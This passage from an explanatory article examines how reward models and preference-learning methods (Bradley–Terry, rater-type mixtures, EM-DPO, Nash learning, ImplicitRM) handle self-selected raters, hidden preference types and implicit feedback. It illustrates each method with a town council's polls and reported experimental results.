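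A false cycle defeats both versions. The bell-curve version always predicts that the answer with the higher mean wins most comparisons, so it can't reproduce a cycle. The categorical version can, because it draws a separate score for each answer in a comparison instead of tracking what one person thinks of both. In fact, at least two sets of scores reproduce the council's shares of 60, 60 and 67 per cent exactly:

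| Scores for A | Scores for B | Scores for C | Highest average and best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (a third of the time) or 1 | 4 (60% of the time) or 0 | Always 3 | C |
| Always 3 | 5 (40% of the time) or 1 | 4 (two thirds of the time) or 0 | A |

A developer who used the first set would choose C, and one who used the second would choose A. The votes give no basis for preferring either set. Each set also makes one plan look uncontroversial, although the town is sharply divided over both A and C.

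### Looking for types of rater

Another approach is to assume that raters belong to a few types and learn separate scores for each. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulate two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. The data record the two temperatures and the choice, but not who made it. A model that instead assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

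Dumoulin and colleagues point out that labels from such a group can at first look inconsistent when the real problem is a missing confounding factor, the annotator's identity. The problem also appeared when they trained a language model on choices from two simulated annotators, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. The model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model trained for either annotator alone. They separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed in the language experiment.

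Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that rater types can be impossible to recover if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose half of the raters value certain features of an answer, such as length or formality, and the other half dislike them equally strongly. If a rater from one half prefers the first of two answers with probability p, a rater from the other half prefers it with probability 1 − p. The pooled share preferring the first answer is therefore 50 per cent for every pair, the same as if nobody cared about these features, so even an unlimited number of raters would not reveal the difference.

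The proof shows only that some mixtures of raters look identical, so it doesn't conflict with the success in the coffee experiment.

The council's totals have the same weakness. They fit both the town's two rankings and the imaginary population of fifteen people with a real cycle. A program that searched for types in the totals could find that population and report a perfect fit, even though more than half of its members would hold rankings that nobody in the town holds.

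Chidambaram and colleagues identify two solutions. One is to collect many varied comparisons from each person, though the number needed grows with the complexity of the reward model. The other is to ask each person to choose the best of three answers instead of two. An earlier result in econometrics guarantees that, under certain conditions, three-way choices reveal the mix of types, even with one choice per person.

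The experiment used simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. The program, EM-DPO, estimates how likely each user is to belong to each type, trains a separate model for each type on the choices weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. Accuracy for the two opposite types was 58 per cent each with three-way choices, and 52 and 55 per cent with two-way choices. For the third type, it was 63 per cent with three-way choices and 65 per cent with two-way choices. Models trained on large amounts of data with the true types known reached 71 to 77 per cent, so a guarantee that holds for unlimited data may bring only a modest gain in practice.

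One condition Chidambaram and colleagues assume is that every type of person is equally likely to receive any given prompt. This is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts at random, but it fails when people choose their own topics, as they do on a public arena and in the council's polls.

Linking each person's votes would help the council a lot. Suppose residents decide separately whether to answer each poll, and an analyst has established from repeat voters that residents hold only two rankings. The analyst can then tell a resident's ranking from a single vote, because the two groups disagree on every pair. About 254 A-first and 221 C-first residents would vote at least once. Counting people instead of votes, the analyst would estimate that 54 per cent of the town ranks the plans A, B, C. That is below the true figure of 60 per cent, but it identifies the right winner and removes the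 cycle.

Linking labels from the same person, even only in pairs, can improve a model's training. Shirali and colleagues derive a partial correction to DPO that needs only these linked pairs. They also give a formula that recovers the ranking by average preference if a rater of every type judges every pair of responses, but it uses only the response pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that, with more than three types, any similar formula that trains the language model directly must also discard the response pairs on which the types disagree.

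That formula was tested on Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of respondent, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Agreement with the average preference rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a reward model and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO.

To use all the data, a developer can train a reward model for each type of respondent and average the scores. Weighting each type by its share of the population, as in poststratification, would also correct for different response rates between types, under that method's usual assumptions.

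### A policy that no rival beats

A third approach is to allow cycles without explaining them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that "a randomly chosen human" prefers one to the other. Because this model doesn't give each answer a single score, it can represent a cycle.

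The developer then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing answers, which may involve chance) that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, playing each option a third of the time guarantees at least an even result on average.

In a cycle of three answers, the equilibrium policy chooses each answer in proportion to the winning margin between the other two. In the council's polls, A beats B by 20 percentage points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 33. The policy therefore chooses B most often, because the margin between A and C is the widest. The next table compares this policy with the top choice of a Bradley–Terry model. The comparison leaves out the penalty that developers usually add to keep a language model close to its starting point.

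| Who responds more | Bradley–Terry choice | How often the Nash policy chooses A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| C-first raters, at twice the rate, on A–C only | A | 37%, 26%, 37% |
| C-first raters, at three times the rate, on A–C only | C | 27%, 45%, 27% |
| A-first raters on A–B and B–C, and C-first raters on A–C, at three times the rate | A | 40%, 21%, 40% |
| C-first raters, at three times the rate, on every pair | C | 0%, 0%, 100% |

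When a false cycle leads the Bradley–Terry model to choose C, the majority's least favourite plan, the Nash policy does somewhat better because it chooses C only 27 per cent of the time. In the two cases where the Bradley–Terry model chooses A despite the cycle, the Nash policy does worse because it chooses C as often as A, although 60 per cent of the town prefers A.

The guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time assumes that the preference model describes one population. With self-selection, the "randomly chosen human" is a random member of whichever group chose to judge that pair, so the guarantee holds only if each pair is put to its own group of raters. If the whole town voted between the policy in the third row of the table and always choosing A, A would win with 57 per cent, counting identical choices as ties.

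Munos and colleagues argue that their method depends less than a reward model does on which answers appear in the data. This is an advantage in the situation Shirali and colleagues describe, because the share that the preference model has to learn for the A–C pair stays the same when raters see the pair less often. But that share still depends on who judges the pair.

They also give an example with three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the mix makes a reward model switch from always choosing one answer to always choosing another, whereas the Nash policy keeps choosing each answer about a third of the time. But the Nash policy can also change suddenly. In the council's case, it always chooses A until the C-first residents' response ratio on A–C passes 1.5, then chooses A and C about half the time each.

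### Reward models from copied answers

Even when users don't rate an answer, a company can record whether they copied it, shared it or moved on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study how to train a reward model on such records. They use the potential-outcomes framework from causal inference, which treats the user's true opinion as existing even when no action reveals it. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act on answers of that kind.

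An uncopied answer could therefore mean that the user disliked it, or liked it but had no reason to copy it. Suppose users like 70 per cent of answers to factual questions and 70 per cent of answers in casual conversation. They copy 80 per cent of the factual answers they like, but only 5 per cent of the conversational ones. The company would record copying rates of 56 and 3.5 per cent. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as a failure would learn that conversational answers are almost always bad.

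The method of Wang and colleagues, ImplicitRM, trains one estimator for the chance that a user likes an answer and another for the chance that the user is inclined to act. It then calculates

chance that an uncopied answer was liked = liked × (1 − inclined to act) ÷ (1 − liked × inclined to act)

With the correct rates, this gives 32 per cent for the factual answers and 69 per cent for the conversational ones. In training, each uncopied conversational answer counts as 69 per cent of a success and 31 per cent of a failure. The program uses these fractions to update both estimators, then recalculates the fractions and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct.

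The method was tested on three public datasets whose answers already had quality or safety labels. Each test simulated copying from those labels, trained a reward model on the simulated copies and compared the resulting scores with the original labels. The table shows the share of variation in the labels that each approach explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as failures | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
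|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when people seldom acted on answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, it led the simplest approach by about 65 percentage points when users acted on 10 per cent of the answers they liked, and by about 10 points when they acted on 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model, to give safer answers. Judged by another AI model, Qwen scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with the simplest reward model and 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM.

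These tests can't settle how to interpret real logs, because a copying rate gives only the product of two chances: that a user likes an answer, and that they copy it if they do. A rate of 3.5 per cent could mean that users like 70 per cent of conversational answers and copy 5 per cent of those, or that they like 5 per cent and copy 70 per cent of those. Swapping the two estimators would leave the fit to the logs unchanged, so a company needs outside evidence, such as direct ratings from a random sample of users, to know which is which.

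ImplicitRM's estimates also depend on the prompt and the answer but not on the user. They can account for people copying code more often than conversation. But if two groups ask the same questions and one copies far more often, the reward model will mostly learn what the frequent copiers like.
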